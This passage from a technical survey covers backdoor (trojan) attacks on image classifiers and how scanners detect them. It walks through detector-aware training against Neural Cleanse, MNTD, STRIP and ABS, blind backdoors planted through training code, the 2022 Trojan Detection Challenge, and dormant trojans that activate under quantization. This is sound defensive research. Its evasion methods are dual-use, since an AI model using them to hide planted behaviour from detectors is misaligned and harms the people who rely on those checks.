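These weak trojans were by-products of ordinary training. In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, Riaz and Yu (2026) made such trojans on purpose by planting a normal trojan and then training the network to classify many triggered pictures correctly. Accuracy on clean pictures barely changed. Neural Cleanse, STRIP, DeBackdoor and FreeEagle all caught the original trojans and missed the weakened ones. FreeEagle looks for a label that dominates the network's internal responses, and its score on CIFAR-10 fell from 2.511 to 0.219, below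 its detection threshold of 1.

DeBackdoor searches for the trigger with the highest attack success rate, using a smoothed version of that rate. On CIFAR-10 the best trigger it found scored 0.91 on the original trojan, 0.16 on the weakened one and 0.11 on a clean network. The weakened trojan also scored slightly above the clean network on digits and traffic signs. These small differences may be a usable signal, but a threshold low enough to catch the weakened trojan could flag many clean networks.

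None of the four defences learns from example trojaned models, so the experiment doesn't show how a detector trained on low-ASR examples would fare. The question-answering results give some reason to think it would do better.

Riaz and Yu also consider how an attacker could use a weakened trojan. An attacker who keeps a copy of the model can test triggered pictures in private and adjust one until it works. This took about two steps of gradient-based adjustment, compared with about 30 to make a clean network assign a clean picture to the target class. Both the picture and the network differ between the two cases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the trojan's contribution, and 30 steps is little work for an attacker anyway. A more practical advantage is that the trojan's successes are better at surviving image processing. Reducing the colour depth and blurring the picture undid 80% of the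 ordinary adversarial changes but almost none of the low-ASR trojan's successes.

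## Training a trojaned model against a known detector

The trojans described so far exploit assumptions that many scanners share. An attacker who knows which scanner a buyer will use can also make that scanner part of the training. In detector-aware training, the attacker chooses the network's weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$L_{\text{normal}}(\theta)+L_{\text{trojan}}(\theta)+\lambda\,D(\theta).$$

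$L_{\text{normal}}$ measures errors on clean inputs, and $L_{\text{trojan}}$ measures how far the network's outputs on triggered inputs are from the attacker's target. $D$ is a signal the detector measures, such as MNTD's suspicion score, and $\lambda$ is the weight on $D$.

Xu and colleagues used this objective to attack MNTD, their own detector. They assumed the attacker had the trained meta-classifier and its queries, and they added the meta-classifier's score to the training loss. The resulting trojaned networks always evaded MNTD, with negligible loss of accuracy and attack success rate.

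### Why one network can satisfy all three terms

MNTD computes one score from 100 outputs of a digit classifier, which has hundreds of thousands of weights. Sahabandu and colleagues argue that so many weights give the attacker enough freedom to plant the trojan, keep the classifier accurate and make the score look normal.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the detector computes $k$ numbers, and the attacker wants to shift them by $b$ without altering $m$ of the network's outputs. For a small change $\Delta$ to the weights, this requires

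$$J_D\,\Delta=b,\qquad J_f\,\Delta=0,$$

where $J_D$ and $J_f$ hold the derivatives of the detector's numbers and of the outputs. There are $k+m$ equations, with one unknown per weight. If there are more weights than equations and the equations are independent, a solution exists. In practice the attacker has more room than this, because the outputs can change as long as the labels stay right.

The equations may not be independent, because some signals are tied to the trojan itself. If a small patch sends every image to the target label, then a small mask for that label exists, and training can't remove it while the patch still works. Training can only stop Neural Cleanse from finding the mask. MNTD has no such guarantee, because its queries probably don't contain the trigger. A trojaned network can therefore produce the same outputs as a clean network on those queries and still respond to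 the trigger.

Training a model to evade a detector can lower the model's accuracy. At its most effective setting, the penalty that Shen and colleagues used against K-Arm's screening step lowered the network's accuracy by 14.5 percentage points. The attack success rate can fall too, and training takes longer. The attacker must also know enough about the detector to compute how its signal changes with the model's weights, or train a substitute detector that behaves similarly.

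### Hiding the small mask from Neural Cleanse

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* shows that an attacker can evade detection without ever seeing the training data or the finished network. The attacker only alters the code that computes the training loss, and this code plants the trojan when the victim trains the network. Since the attacker can't tune the weights of the loss terms by trial and error, the code balances them automatically.

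To evade Neural Cleanse, the code runs the scanner's search during training and teaches the network to classify pictures correctly when they carry the pattern the search finds. Gradient Shaping similarly teaches a network to ignore inexact triggers, but it creates them by altering copies of the trigger instead of using the scanner's search.

The experiment used an ImageNet classifier with a nine-pixel trigger and the target label "hen". Neural Cleanse recovered a small mask from an ordinary trojaned network, but the mask it recovered from the network trained to evade it was larger than the one from a clean network. The trigger still worked on 99.94% of pictures, so Neural Cleanse had failed to find a nine-pixel mask that existed. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 0.9 percentage points to 68.2%.

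The comparison covers one network of each kind, so it shows that evasion is possible but not how reliable it is. Neural Cleanse flags only unusually small masks, but a defender could also treat an oversized mask as a possible sign of a trojan, since it means the label is unusually hard to reach. An attacker who expected this could aim for a mask of ordinary size.

The proposed countermeasure is to check the training code as it runs. The extra loss terms require extra passes through the network, which change the recorded sequence of computations. A developer can compare that sequence with a trusted, signed copy at every training step. This helps people who train their own networks with borrowed code, but not a buyer who receives a finished model.

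The same approach works against detectors that look for differences in a network's internal representations. The penalty then measures the distance between the representations of triggered and clean inputs, and training reduces it. *Blind Backdoors* describes this as an easy way to evade activation clustering and spectral signatures. The attack also evaded SentiNet, with a 0.3-point drop in accuracy. Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for poisoned examples in the training data, which a buyer doesn't have, and SentiNet examines individual inputs for regions that dominate the prediction. None of the three is a model-level scanner, so these results add little to what a buyer should expect from a scan of the model alone.

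### Adjusting the trigger along with the network

In the attacks described so far, the trigger stays fixed while the weights change. In *A Tale of Evil Twins*, Pang, Ji and colleagues (2020) alternate between adjusting the trigger and the weights, which gives the attacker more ways to evade a detector.

They explain the advantage with a simpler case, in which the attacker wants the network to mislabel one particular picture. The picture lies at distance $h$ from the boundary between the two labels. The attacker can either move the picture across the boundary or change the network so that the boundary bulges out to reach the picture. A bulge also changes the label of every other input inside it, and these side effects may expose the attack.

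Pang and colleagues model the bulge as a cap cut from a sphere in $d$ dimensions. For a shallow cap, the volume is roughly proportional to $h^{(d+1)/2}$. If the attacker moves the picture a fraction $z$ of the way to the boundary, the bulge only has to cover the rest, and its volume shrinks to about

$$(1-z)^{(d+1)/2}$$

of what it was. With $d=50$ and $z=0.05$, this is about 27%, so a small change to the picture removes most of the side effects. In an experiment on traffic signs, changing the pictures by 5% of what an attack on the picture alone would need reduced the side effects by more than 48%.

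Pang and colleagues based their trojan attack on TrojanNN, which designs a trigger to activate chosen neurons and then retrains the network to respond to it. Their version optimises the trigger and the network together and adds penalties aimed at two detectors. One penalty, aimed at Neural Cleanse, keeps the trigger's mask small. The other, aimed at STRIP, makes the network less certain about mixtures of triggered and clean pictures, because STRIP flags inputs whose mixtures get consistently confident predictions.

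In tests on traffic signs with triggers 40% as wide as the picture, the optimised trojan's Neural Cleanse anomaly index was more than 2 lower than ordinary TrojanNN's, a large difference given that the scanner's threshold is 2. STRIP's F1 score, which combines missed triggers and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, was more than 0.3 lower for the optimised trojan. Both trojans used triggers of the same size, so size alone doesn't explain the differences.

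Pang and colleagues also trained against their own reimplementation of ABS. They report that on CIFAR-10, the best pattern ABS recovered worked on nearly 100% of pictures for the ordinary trojan, but on 40% for the optimised one at the same trigger width. A pattern that works on 40% of pictures would be weak evidence of a trojan, since Liu and colleagues had found patterns that worked on up to 80% in clean networks.

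### When the detector retrains too

A defender can respond to an evasive trojan by retraining the detector on examples of it, and the attacker can then train against the new detector. Sahabandu and colleagues treat this exchange as a repeated game. Let $z$ be a network's output on a random input, with distribution $q_C$ for clean networks and $q_T$ for trojaned ones. The detector $h(z)$ estimates the probability that $z$ came from a clean network. The two sides contest the value

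$$V=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_T}\log\big(1-h(z)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_C}\log h(z).$$

The detector adjusts $h$ to raise $V$. The attacker adjusts the trojaned network to lower it, while also keeping $L_{\text{normal}}$ and $L_{\text{trojan}}$ low.

For fixed distributions, the best possible detector is $h(z)=q_C(z)/(q_C(z)+q_T(z))$. Putting this into the formula gives

$$V=-2\log 2+2\,\mathrm{JS}(q_T,q_C),$$

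where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence that DistScan also uses. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so the attacker does best by making $q_T=q_C$. Sahabandu and colleagues prove that the game's optimal solution has this property. In an earlier paper, Sahabandu and colleagues put the conclusion more strongly, claiming that the attacker wins "with probability one".

The proof covers only detectors that use these outputs. A trojaned network can match a clean one on random inputs and still differ in its weights or on better-chosen queries. The proof also assumes the game reaches its optimum, which alternating rounds of training don't guarantee.

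The experiments suggest that they didn't reach it. Sahabandu and colleagues ran 20 rounds against MNTD on pictures and spoken commands. The table gives MNTD's AUROC on ordinary trojans, then on evasive ones when the attacker trained last and when the detector did. The final column shows how much less accurate the evasive networks were on clean inputs than ordinary trojaned ones.

| Task and trigger | Ordinary trojan | Attacker last | Detector last | Accuracy lost (points) |
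|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, patch | 99.8% | 0% | 62.3% | 0.1 |
| Digits, overlay | 100% | 0% | 83.1% | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 97.8% | 0% | 88.3% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, overlay | 96.6% | 0% | 87.8% | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-100, patch | 98.6% | 0% | 78.1% | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-100, overlay | 93.8% | 0% | 86.6% | 5.3 |
| Speech, short sound | 99.4% | 3.6% | 27.7% | 8.5 |
| Speech, overlay | 99.9% | 0% | 75.3% | 9.0 |

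If trojaned and clean networks gave identical outputs, the AUROC would be 50% no matter who trained last. An AUROC of 0% means that the attacker overshot and made every trojaned network look cleaner than every clean one. A defender could catch these networks by flagging unusually low scores as well as high ones, but an attacker could respond by aiming for a typical clean score instead of the lowest possible one.

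When the trigger was a short sound in spoken commands, even a detector retrained on the evasive trojans still tended to rank them as cleaner than the clean networks. Perhaps it had not been trained enough in that round.

Training against the detector reduced performance only slightly on digits, but more on the harder tasks. On spoken commands, accuracy fell from about 83% to 74–75%, which a buyer might notice if the seller had advertised the usual figure. For the CIFAR-100 overlay, the attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 91.1%. Twenty rounds of training took 46 to 78 hours, depending on the task, which is practical for an attacker who expects many people to download the model.

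When a scanner is published and stays fixed, the attacker can train a trojaned model to evade it. To update the scanner in response, a defender would have to work out the new attack and reproduce it, and few buyers could do that for a single downloaded model.

Sahabandu and colleagues also report success against Neural Cleanse, STRIP and TABOR, but in these tests they changed the trojan as well, to an all-to-all one, and did not train against any of the three detectors. On digits with a patch trigger, the AUROC fell from 87.5% to 55.9% for Neural Cleanse, from 83.8% to 36.7% for STRIP and from 83.1% to 57.0% for TABOR. They describe all the scores as close to or below chance, although Neural Cleanse and TABOR both stayed at about 67% for the speech overlay.

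The all-to-all trojan alone could account for most of this. When Xu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on all-to-all trojans with no evasion training, its AUROC was 51.5% on digits and 52.3% on CIFAR-10. Sahabandu and colleagues didn't test an all-to-all trojan without the training against MNTD, which would have settled the question. But the loss of detection they found with MNTD must come mainly from the training, because Xu and colleagues' MNTD had scored 99.95% and 98.6% on ordinary all-to-all trojans.

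### Choosing part of the detector after the attack

Xu and colleagues suggest keeping the meta-classifier's parameters secret. They also propose MNTD-robust, which doesn't need the method itself to be secret. The defender draws the parameters of a meta-classifier $h_r$ at random and never trains them. Using the same shadow models as before, the defender tunes only the queries, by minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(h_r(R(g_i)),\,b_i\big).$$

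The defender thus tunes the queries to a classifier that did not exist when the attacker released the model. Drawing a new classifier takes little time, because most of MNTD's training time goes to the shadow models, which the defender can reuse. On digits, training the ordinary meta-classifier took about two minutes, compared with about 14 hours for the shadow models.

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD-robust against an attacker who drew a different random meta-classifier from the defender's, tuned queries for it and trained trojaned networks to evade it. Across nine combinations of task and trigger, MNTD-robust had an average AUROC of 96% on ordinary trojaned networks and 89% on the evasive ones. Its lowest AUROC on the evasive networks was 75.6%, for an overlay trigger on CIFAR-10.

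Evasion training lowered MNTD-robust's detection scores in all nine cases, compared with its own scores on ordinary trojans. The paper's claim that evasion training sometimes made trojans easier to detect holds only when MNTD-robust's scores on the evasive trojans are compared with plain MNTD's scores on ordinary ones.

The defender must hide the random draw and the queries tuned for it, at least until the attacker can no longer change the model. Xu and colleagues allow the defender to use one draw for a whole batch of models. That could be risky for a repository that scans uploads and announces the verdicts, because an attacker could submit many versions of a model and learn from the rejections without seeing the meta-classifier.

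A stronger attacker would not stop at one substitute. The attacker can draw many random meta-classifiers and penalise the average score,

$$L_{\text{normal}}(\theta)+L_{\text{trojan}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[D_r(\theta)\big],$$

where $D_r$ is the score from draw $r$. Training against a single draw already lowered detection by others, so part of the evasion carries over. Averaging should carry over better, because the draws all judge networks by their outputs and all tune their queries on similar shadow models. Xu and colleagues did not test such an attack, so their 89% is the result against a fairly weak opponent.

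The closest evidence comes from the 20-round game, where the attacker faced a series of detectors. The final detector still scored 62–88% in seven of the eight tests, but it had just been trained on the evasive trojans. MNTD-robust is not trained on such examples and might do worse against the same networks.

Secrecy helps Neural Cleanse less than it helps a trained detector, because Neural Cleanse has no trained parameters to hide and anyone can run its search. A defender could hide which scanner they use, but only a limited number have been published, and an attacker can train against several.

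### Combining detectors

An attacker who expects several detectors can replace $\lambda D$ with a sum of penalties, $\sum_j\lambda_jD_j$. This becomes difficult if lowering one detector's signal raises another's. Pang and colleagues found such a conflict in their experiments on individual pictures. On a subset of ImageNet, changing the picture more and the network less reduced the detection rate of a test for distortions in the network from 63% to 44%, but raised that of a test for altered pictures from 17% to 53%. The attacker could still balance the two changes. At an intermediate setting on CIFAR-10, two tests for altered pictures had detection rates of 29% and 43%, and the test of the network had a rate of 29%.

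Pang and colleagues also built a combined detector to catch their optimised trojans. It uses Neural Cleanse to recover a candidate trigger, stamps this on a clean image and mixes the result with an incoming image in varying proportions. If the incoming image carries the real trigger, the network's confidence should stay high in every mixture, because one of the two triggers always dominates. The confidence should vary more if the incoming image is clean.

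Combining STRIP with Neural Cleanse improved on plain STRIP by less than 0.2 in F1 score, with the smallest gains on small triggers. Against ordinary TrojanNN, the combination did worse than plain STRIP. The gain may be small partly because the method needs a useful trigger from Neural Cleanse, and the attacker had trained the network to keep Neural Cleanse from finding one. The method also screens inputs at run time, so it doesn't help a buyer decide whether to install the model.

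A buyer could instead run several model-level scanners and reject any model that at least one of them flags. The attacker's model then has to pass every scanner, but so do models from honest suppliers. If five scanners each wrongly flagged 5% of clean models, and their errors were independent, the buyer would reject about 23% of clean models. Raising the thresholds to avoid this would make each scanner easier to evade.

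The gain from using several scanners depends on how much their evidence differs. Neural Cleanse and TABOR run similar searches, so a network that evades one will often evade the other. Trigger inversion, a meta-classifier and a weight detector have less in common, and an attacker would have to evade all three with the same weights. None of these experiments tested such an attack, so it is unknown how much accuracy and attack success rate would fall.

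## Whether evasion carries over to detectors the attacker has not seen

A trojaned network trained to evade Neural Cleanse or MNTD may still differ from clean networks in ways that another detector measures. Evasion transfers if it also works against detectors the attacker did not train against. To achieve this, the attacker has to make trojaned networks resemble clean ones in general.

This goal has an exact form. Let $P$ be the distribution of weights among clean networks, $Q$ the distribution among the attacker's trojaned networks, and $\delta$ the total variation distance between them. The task-distance analysis used the same measure to compare inputs and labels, but here it compares two populations of networks. At any threshold, a detector's rate of catching trojaned networks can exceed its rate of flagging clean ones by at most $\delta$, so for every possible detector

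$$\mathrm{AUROC}\;\le\;\frac12+\delta-\frac{\delta^2}{2}.$$

If $\delta$ is 0.1, no detector can score above 59.5%. If $\delta$ is 1, a perfect detector exists, though perhaps nobody has found it yet.

For a detector that uses only a network's outputs, $\delta$ is the distance between the two distributions of outputs. This distance is never larger than the distance between the distributions of weights and can be much smaller. *On the Existence of a Trojaned Twin Model* proves that, under mild assumptions, there is a trojaned model whose outputs are very close to a clean model's. This result limits how well MNTD can detect such a model, but it doesn't limit a detector that reads the weights.

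### Matching, specificity and randomisation

Mazeika, Zou and colleagues tried to build generally evasive trojans in *How Hard is Trojan Detection in DNNs?* (2023). Their method is based on distribution matching, specificity and randomisation, according to a set of Chinese reading notes on the paper, *论文阅读笔记——How Hard Is Trojan Detection In Dnns*.

Distribution matching brings the population of trojaned networks close to the population of clean ones. It is based on the Wasserstein distance,

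$$W(P,Q)=\inf_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(\theta,\theta')\sim\gamma}\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert,$$

where $\gamma$ is a way of pairing clean networks $\theta$ with trojaned networks $\theta'$. In words, $W$ is the average distance between partners under the best possible pairing. Finding that pairing is impractical, but each trojaned network starts as a copy of a clean one, and pairing it with its own starting point gives an upper bound on $W$. The attacker therefore keeps each network close to its starting point in both weights and outputs.

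Gradient Shaping also aims for specificity, by training a network to correctly classify pictures that contain wrong triggers. But clean networks make mistakes when a random patch or overlay covers part of a picture, so a network that made none would stand out. Mazeika, Zou and colleagues instead train the trojaned network to respond to wrong triggers as the clean network it started from does.

Randomisation corrects a side effect of matching. If training moves every trojaned network slightly in the same direction, trojaned and clean networks can be easy to tell apart even when the two populations are close in Wasserstein distance. For example, if trojan training shifts each of 100 independent weight statistics by 0.3 standard deviations, a detector that uses one statistic has an AUROC of about 58%, but a detector that uses all 100 has an AUROC of about 98%.

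Mazeika, Zou and colleagues ran into this problem when a simple logistic regression on summary statistics of the weights easily detected networks trained with matching. They then encouraged each network's weight statistics to shift in their own random direction, so that the shifts in different networks no longer point the same way. In the example above, a detector could then measure only a network's distance from the average clean one, which would give an AUROC of about 67%.

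The experiments covered more than 6,000 classifiers of digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with patch and overlay triggers. The six detectors were Neural Cleanse, ABS, MNTD, the logistic regression on weight statistics, and two simple tests of accuracy and specificity. Detectors that learn from examples could train on the evasive trojans. Overall, the evasive networks were harder to detect than standard trojaned ones, and their accuracy and attack success rates were similar.

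The evasive networks were also harder to reverse-engineer, which surprised Mazeika, Zou and colleagues because they had not trained the networks for this. Neural Cleanse identified the target label almost perfectly in standard trojans but did little better than guessing in evasive ones. Neural Cleanse and ABS located the trigger about as well as in standard trojans, but MNTD and the weight-statistics detector, adapted to the same task, did worse. A buyer might therefore have good reason to suspect such a network but be unable to work out what the trojan does.

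According to the reading notes, reviewers for the ICLR machine-learning conference objected that the paper compared its trojans only with two old attacks known to be easy to detect, not with earlier evasive ones. A more damaging objection was that standard trojans evaded the weight-statistics detector better than the evasive ones did, even though randomisation was meant to defeat that kind of detector.

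### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

Several of the same researchers organised the Trojan Detection Challenge, which had a $50,000 prize pool. Mazeika and colleagues report that 193 teams joined and 70 of them made a total of 1,210 submissions. The primary round had four tracks and was followed by a final round.

In the detection track, entrants had to classify networks as trojaned or clean. The organisers trained 3,000 networks for it, half of them trojaned, and split them equally into training, validation and test sets. Two analysis tracks used 2,000 trojaned networks each. Entrants had to name the target label in one and mark where the trigger went in the other. These networks contained the organisers' own evasive trojans, trained with matching and specificity, and each network had a different random pattern as its trigger.

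In the evasion track, each team received 200 clean digit classifiers and 200 specifications, each giving a trigger and a target label. The team had to return 200 trojaned networks that met the specifications and were hard to detect.

The rules of the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) barred teams from training additional networks for their detectors, because this would have favoured teams with more computing power. Teams could use any feature derived from the weights, as well as statistics of the unlabelled test networks as a group, for example by clustering them.

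The table compares the best entries with the organisers' three standard detectors. The score for trigger location is intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover.

| Task | Measure | Best entry | Neural Cleanse | MNTD | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, primary round | AUROC | 99.98% | 73.7% | 63.4% | 62.9% |
| Target label | Accuracy | 98.6% | 55.7% | 28.6% | 41.6% |
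| Trigger location | Intersection over union | 28.4% | 6.6% | 5.5% | not tested |
| Detection, final round | AUROC | 100% | 60.3% | 49.8% | 49.0% |

Locating the trigger was by far the hardest task. The best method scored 28.4%, the same score two equally large patches get if they share about 44% of their area, so it typically found roughly the right location but not the trigger's exact outline.

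The scores for Neural Cleanse and ABS may understate what those scanners can do. In *Primary Round Concluded*, a post on the competition forum, Mantas Mazeika (mmazeika, 2022) wrote that the organisers had rewritten Neural Cleanse and adapted ABS to run on the competition's networks. They had not yet asked the scanners' original developers to check either version.

### How the evasion track was scored

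According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page, the scoring server rejected any submission whose 200 networks had an average attack success rate below 97%. It then ran three detectors on the networks and took the highest AUROC as the team's score, where lower was better.

One detector looked only at accuracy on clean pictures. Another tested specificity by stamping random triggers on pictures and averaging the network's output probabilities. If $\bar p_c$ is the average probability of label $c$, its suspicion score is

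$$s=\sum_c \bar p_c\log \bar p_c .$$

This is the negative of the entropy. For a digit classifier whose predictions are spread evenly over ten labels, $s$ is about −2.30. If half of the random triggers activate the trojan and the other predictions stay evenly spread, the target label's average probability is 0.55 and $s$ rises to about −1.68.

The last detector was MNTD, which the server trained on each team's own submission. The server split the submitted networks into five groups, trained MNTD on four groups and clean networks, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. mmazeika (2022), in *Test phase has started*, reminded teams that they could run the scoring code themselves, so they had access to all three detectors.

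| Trojans | Highest AUROC among the three detectors |
|---|---|
| Standard trojans | 94.1% |
| Organisers' evasive trojans | 73.9% |
| HRI | 54.2% |
| NJUST | 52.6% |
| Di Tang | 49.3% |

The organisers' evasive trojans in this comparison did not use randomisation. Matching and specificity made detection harder, but the best detector still ranked a trojaned network above a clean one about three times in four. The winning entries reduced MNTD to chance even though it had been trained on trojans from those same entries. Mazeika and colleagues believed nobody had done this before. In the repeated game described above, by contrast, retraining restored much of MNTD's accuracy in most tests.

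The scoring rule had a flaw. It counted an AUROC of 20% as better for the attacker than 50%, although reversing the detector's scores would turn 20% into 80%. A rule that allowed for reversal would have used

$$\max_j\,\max\big(A_j,\;1-A_j\big),$$

where $A_j$ is the AUROC of detector $j$.

Random variation helps explain why pushing detector scores below 50% helped teams. With 200 trojaned and 200 clean networks, an AUROC at chance level varies by about 2.9 percentage points from sample to sample. If all three detectors were at chance and their errors were independent, the highest of their scores would average about 52%. A team that pushed the accuracy and specificity tests far below 50% would be judged on MNTD alone and, with MNTD at chance, would average 50%. The winning teams pushed both tests below 50%.

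The flaw doesn't account for the whole improvement. Mazeika and colleagues found that all the winning entries were harder to detect than the organisers' evasive trojans, even after allowing for reversed scores. The order of the top three is less certain because the gaps between them are about the size of the random variation.

### The final round

For the final round, the organisers used NJUST's method to make 500 new trojaned digit classifiers and mixed them with 500 clean ones. Teams then tried to detect the trojans.

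Participants had no labelled examples of this attack. In *Final Round Dataset*, mmazeika (2022) explained that the organisers withheld a training set to test how well detectors from the primary round coped with a changed attack. Each team could make five submissions (Trojan Detection Challenge, *Detection Track*, 2022), and the submission window was only about three days.

Di Tang and a team called IUB both scored 100%, and a team called Exness scored 99.7%. On 1,000 networks, a chance-level AUROC varies by about 1.8 points, so the results for MNTD and ABS are indistinguishable from guessing. Neural Cleanse's 60.3% reflects a real signal but is too weak to be useful. All three standard detectors did much worse than they had on the organisers' evasive trojans.

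By the bound given earlier, an AUROC close to 100% means that $\delta$ is close to 1. The distributions of trojaned and clean networks therefore hardly overlapped, even though MNTD had failed to distinguish them.

### How the winning detectors used the weights

Exness summarised each layer's weights with simple statistics, like the TrojAI detector described earlier, and trained simple regression models on those statistics. This worked well on digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Exness also used trigger inversion for part of its entry. IUB treated the weights as a long sequence and gave them to a deep network for classifying time series.

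*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* later showed that this takes only a logistic regression on the 1,000 positions in the sorted weights that individually best separate clean from trojaned networks. The study used 250 labelled networks per dataset from the detection track and held out a tenth of them for testing.

| Networks | AUROC, unsorted weights | AUROC, sorted weights |
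|---|---|---|
| Digits | 54% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 44% | 90% |

In one group of image classifiers from TrojAI, the average size of a network's weights did not help distinguish trojaned networks from clean ones. A detector given a separate weight size for each layer was right 64% of the time. The evidence of a trojan is in how the changes are distributed over the network, and a detector has to learn that pattern from examples.

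How far such learning carries over depends on how the test networks differ from the training networks. On pictures of clothing, the sorted version of the study's detector scored between 83% and 100% when trained on networks with one type of trigger and tested on networks with another. It scored 52% on a TrojAI round whose test networks differed from the training networks in their triggers and in other respects. The only detector to exceed 80% on that round used a form of trigger inversion.

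### Two readings of the result

The competition's results can be read as favouring defenders. NJUST made its trojans nearly invisible to three detectors, including one that trained on them, but detectors that NJUST had not trained against still exposed them fully. Those detectors had learned from other trojans and needed no labelled examples of NJUST's. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that it may be difficult to insert a trojan without leaving a large mark on the weights.

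The competition may understate what attackers can do. The scoring rule gave NJUST no reward for hiding changes in the weights, so the final round doesn't show how hard hiding them would be. The competition also ended as soon as the new detectors had won, and nobody then trained trojans to evade them, although an attacker could penalise layer statistics as directly as MNTD's score. Randomisation was an early attempt at this, and the reviewers' objection suggests that it didn't work well, but one unsuccessful attempt is little evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve.

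Defenders also had advantages that a buyer lacks. The detection track had given them 250 labelled digit classifiers, half of them trojaned, with the same architecture and the same distribution of triggers and target labels as in the final round. They then received 1,000 unlabelled networks, all known to come from the same competition, and could search them for clusters, which a buyer with a single downloaded model cannot do. Mazeika and colleagues don't say whether the winners looked for clusters.

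The final round also used only small digit classifiers. In the primary round, detection was near-perfect on larger image classifiers, but the labelled examples there came from the same attack being tested.

The evidence supports a limited version of the defenders' reading, which is that training against a few detectors that examine outputs does not hide a trojan from detectors that examine weights. The stronger claim that trojans always leave a detectable mark would need to be tested against attackers who try to remove that mark.

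### An experiment that would separate them

The final-round networks are public in the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Final Round Dataset* (2022), so researchers could continue where the competition stopped. A new group of attackers would receive the winning weight detectors and try to evade them while keeping the attack success rate above 97% and accuracy close to that of clean networks. A separate group would build detectors of different designs and keep them secret until the attackers had submitted their networks.

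If the defenders' reading is right, the secret detectors should still perform well after the attackers have beaten the known ones. If the attackers' reading is right, the secret detectors should fall to near chance too, or recover only after training on labelled examples of the new attack. The researchers could measure how much the detectors depend on such examples by giving them 0, 10, 50 and 250. They would also have to allow for reversed scores and present each network by itself, so that no detector could learn from the rest of the batch.

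The experiment would need another control, because the weight detectors may have been detecting something other than trojans. The organisers made the primary round's trojaned networks by training clean networks further. Mazeika and colleagues do not mention any further training for the clean networks in the comparison, so a detector could have learned to recognise the extra training. The control would be clean networks given the same amount of further training, with the same matching penalties but no trigger. If the detectors' scores dropped sharply with these networks in the comparison, much of their earlier success would have come from recognising fine-tuning, and they would raise false alarms about honest suppliers' fine-tuned models.

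## Trojans that stay inactive until the model is compressed or fine-tuned

A dormant trojan does nothing in the released weights, even when the input carries the correct trigger. It starts to work only after the buyer changes the weights, usually by quantization, pruning or fine-tuning. The trojans in the 2022 competition were hard to detect, but they were already active in the submitted networks, so anyone who knew the trigger could have applied it and seen it work.

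Quantization stores a model's weights with less precision, for example as 8-bit whole numbers instead of 32-bit decimals, so the model needs less memory and runs faster. Pruning removes weights that seem to matter little. Fine-tuning continues the training on the user's own data. All three are routine, and a buyer may have to compress a large model to run it on a phone.

Unlike an active patch trojan, a dormant one may have no small mask for Neural Cleanse to find. A clean scan result may therefore be correct for the file that was examined. The mistake is to apply that result after the model is compressed or fine-tuned, when the model that runs is no longer the one that was scanned.

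### How rounding can activate a trojan

Suppose a compression format rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.5, so every value from 0.25 up to 0.75 becomes 0.5. Suppose also that a trojan's trigger changes the network's answer only if one particular weight is at least 0.4. If the attacker releases the network with that weight at 0.3, the trigger has no effect until the buyer compresses the network, which raises the weight to 0.5. The same network with the weight at 0.6 would compress to an identical file, but its trigger would also work before compression.

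More generally, if $s$ is the step between stored values, every weight $w$ with

$$q-\tfrac{s}{2}\;\le\; w\;<\;q+\tfrac{s}{2}$$

becomes $q$. For a network with $n$ weights, the full-precision networks that compress to one trojaned network fill an $n$-dimensional box with sides of length $s$. The attacker needs a network inside this box that behaves normally. Nothing guarantees that one exists, but with millions of weights there is a lot of room to look.

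Real formats have much smaller steps. If a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, an 8-bit format has steps of about 0.008, so rounding moves each weight by at most 0.004. Ordinary rounding does little harm because the errors mostly cancel. For a neuron that adds 1,000 inputs of size 1, independent rounding errors typically shift the total by about 0.07. If the attacker makes all the errors have the same sign, the shift can reach 3.9.

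Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021) reported the attack described in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* to the developers of TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running models on small devices. The developers confirmed that adjusting the software would not prevent the attack, because the weakness comes from quantizing a finished model, whatever program does the quantizing.

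### Image classifiers before and after quantization

Three groups demonstrated dormant trojans in image classifiers in 2021. In *Qu-ANTI-zation*, Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues tested four types of network on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Ma and colleagues tested three types of network on digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and compressed the networks with TensorFlow Lite. In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, Tian, Suya and colleagues tested three types on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. All three groups used a small square as the trigger. The table gives the range of attack success rates across network types.

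| Source | Task | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 9–29% | 31–99% | 94–100% |
| Hong and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet | 0.4–22% | 94–99% | 96–100% |
| Ma and colleagues | Digits | 0.2–1.0% | 99–100% | not tested |
| Ma and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.5–0.8% | 99–100% | not tested |
| Ma and colleagues | Traffic signs | 0.3–0.4% | 99–100% | not tested |
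| Tian and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | not given | 80–100% | not tested |
| Tian and colleagues | Traffic signs | not given | 74–100% | not tested |

Tian and colleagues report the uncompressed networks' accuracy on triggered images instead of an attack success rate (ASR). This accuracy was within about 1.3 percentage points of the networks' accuracy on clean images, so the trigger had almost no effect before quantization.

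Some of Hong and colleagues' trojans were partly active at full precision. An attack success rate of about 10% on CIFAR-10 is unremarkable if the test pictures include the target class, but one CIFAR-10 network had a rate of 29%. A Tiny ImageNet network had a rate of 22%, where a clean network would score about 0.5%. The CIFAR-10 network's rate rose only to 31% at 8 bits, and its trojan became reliable only at 4 bits.

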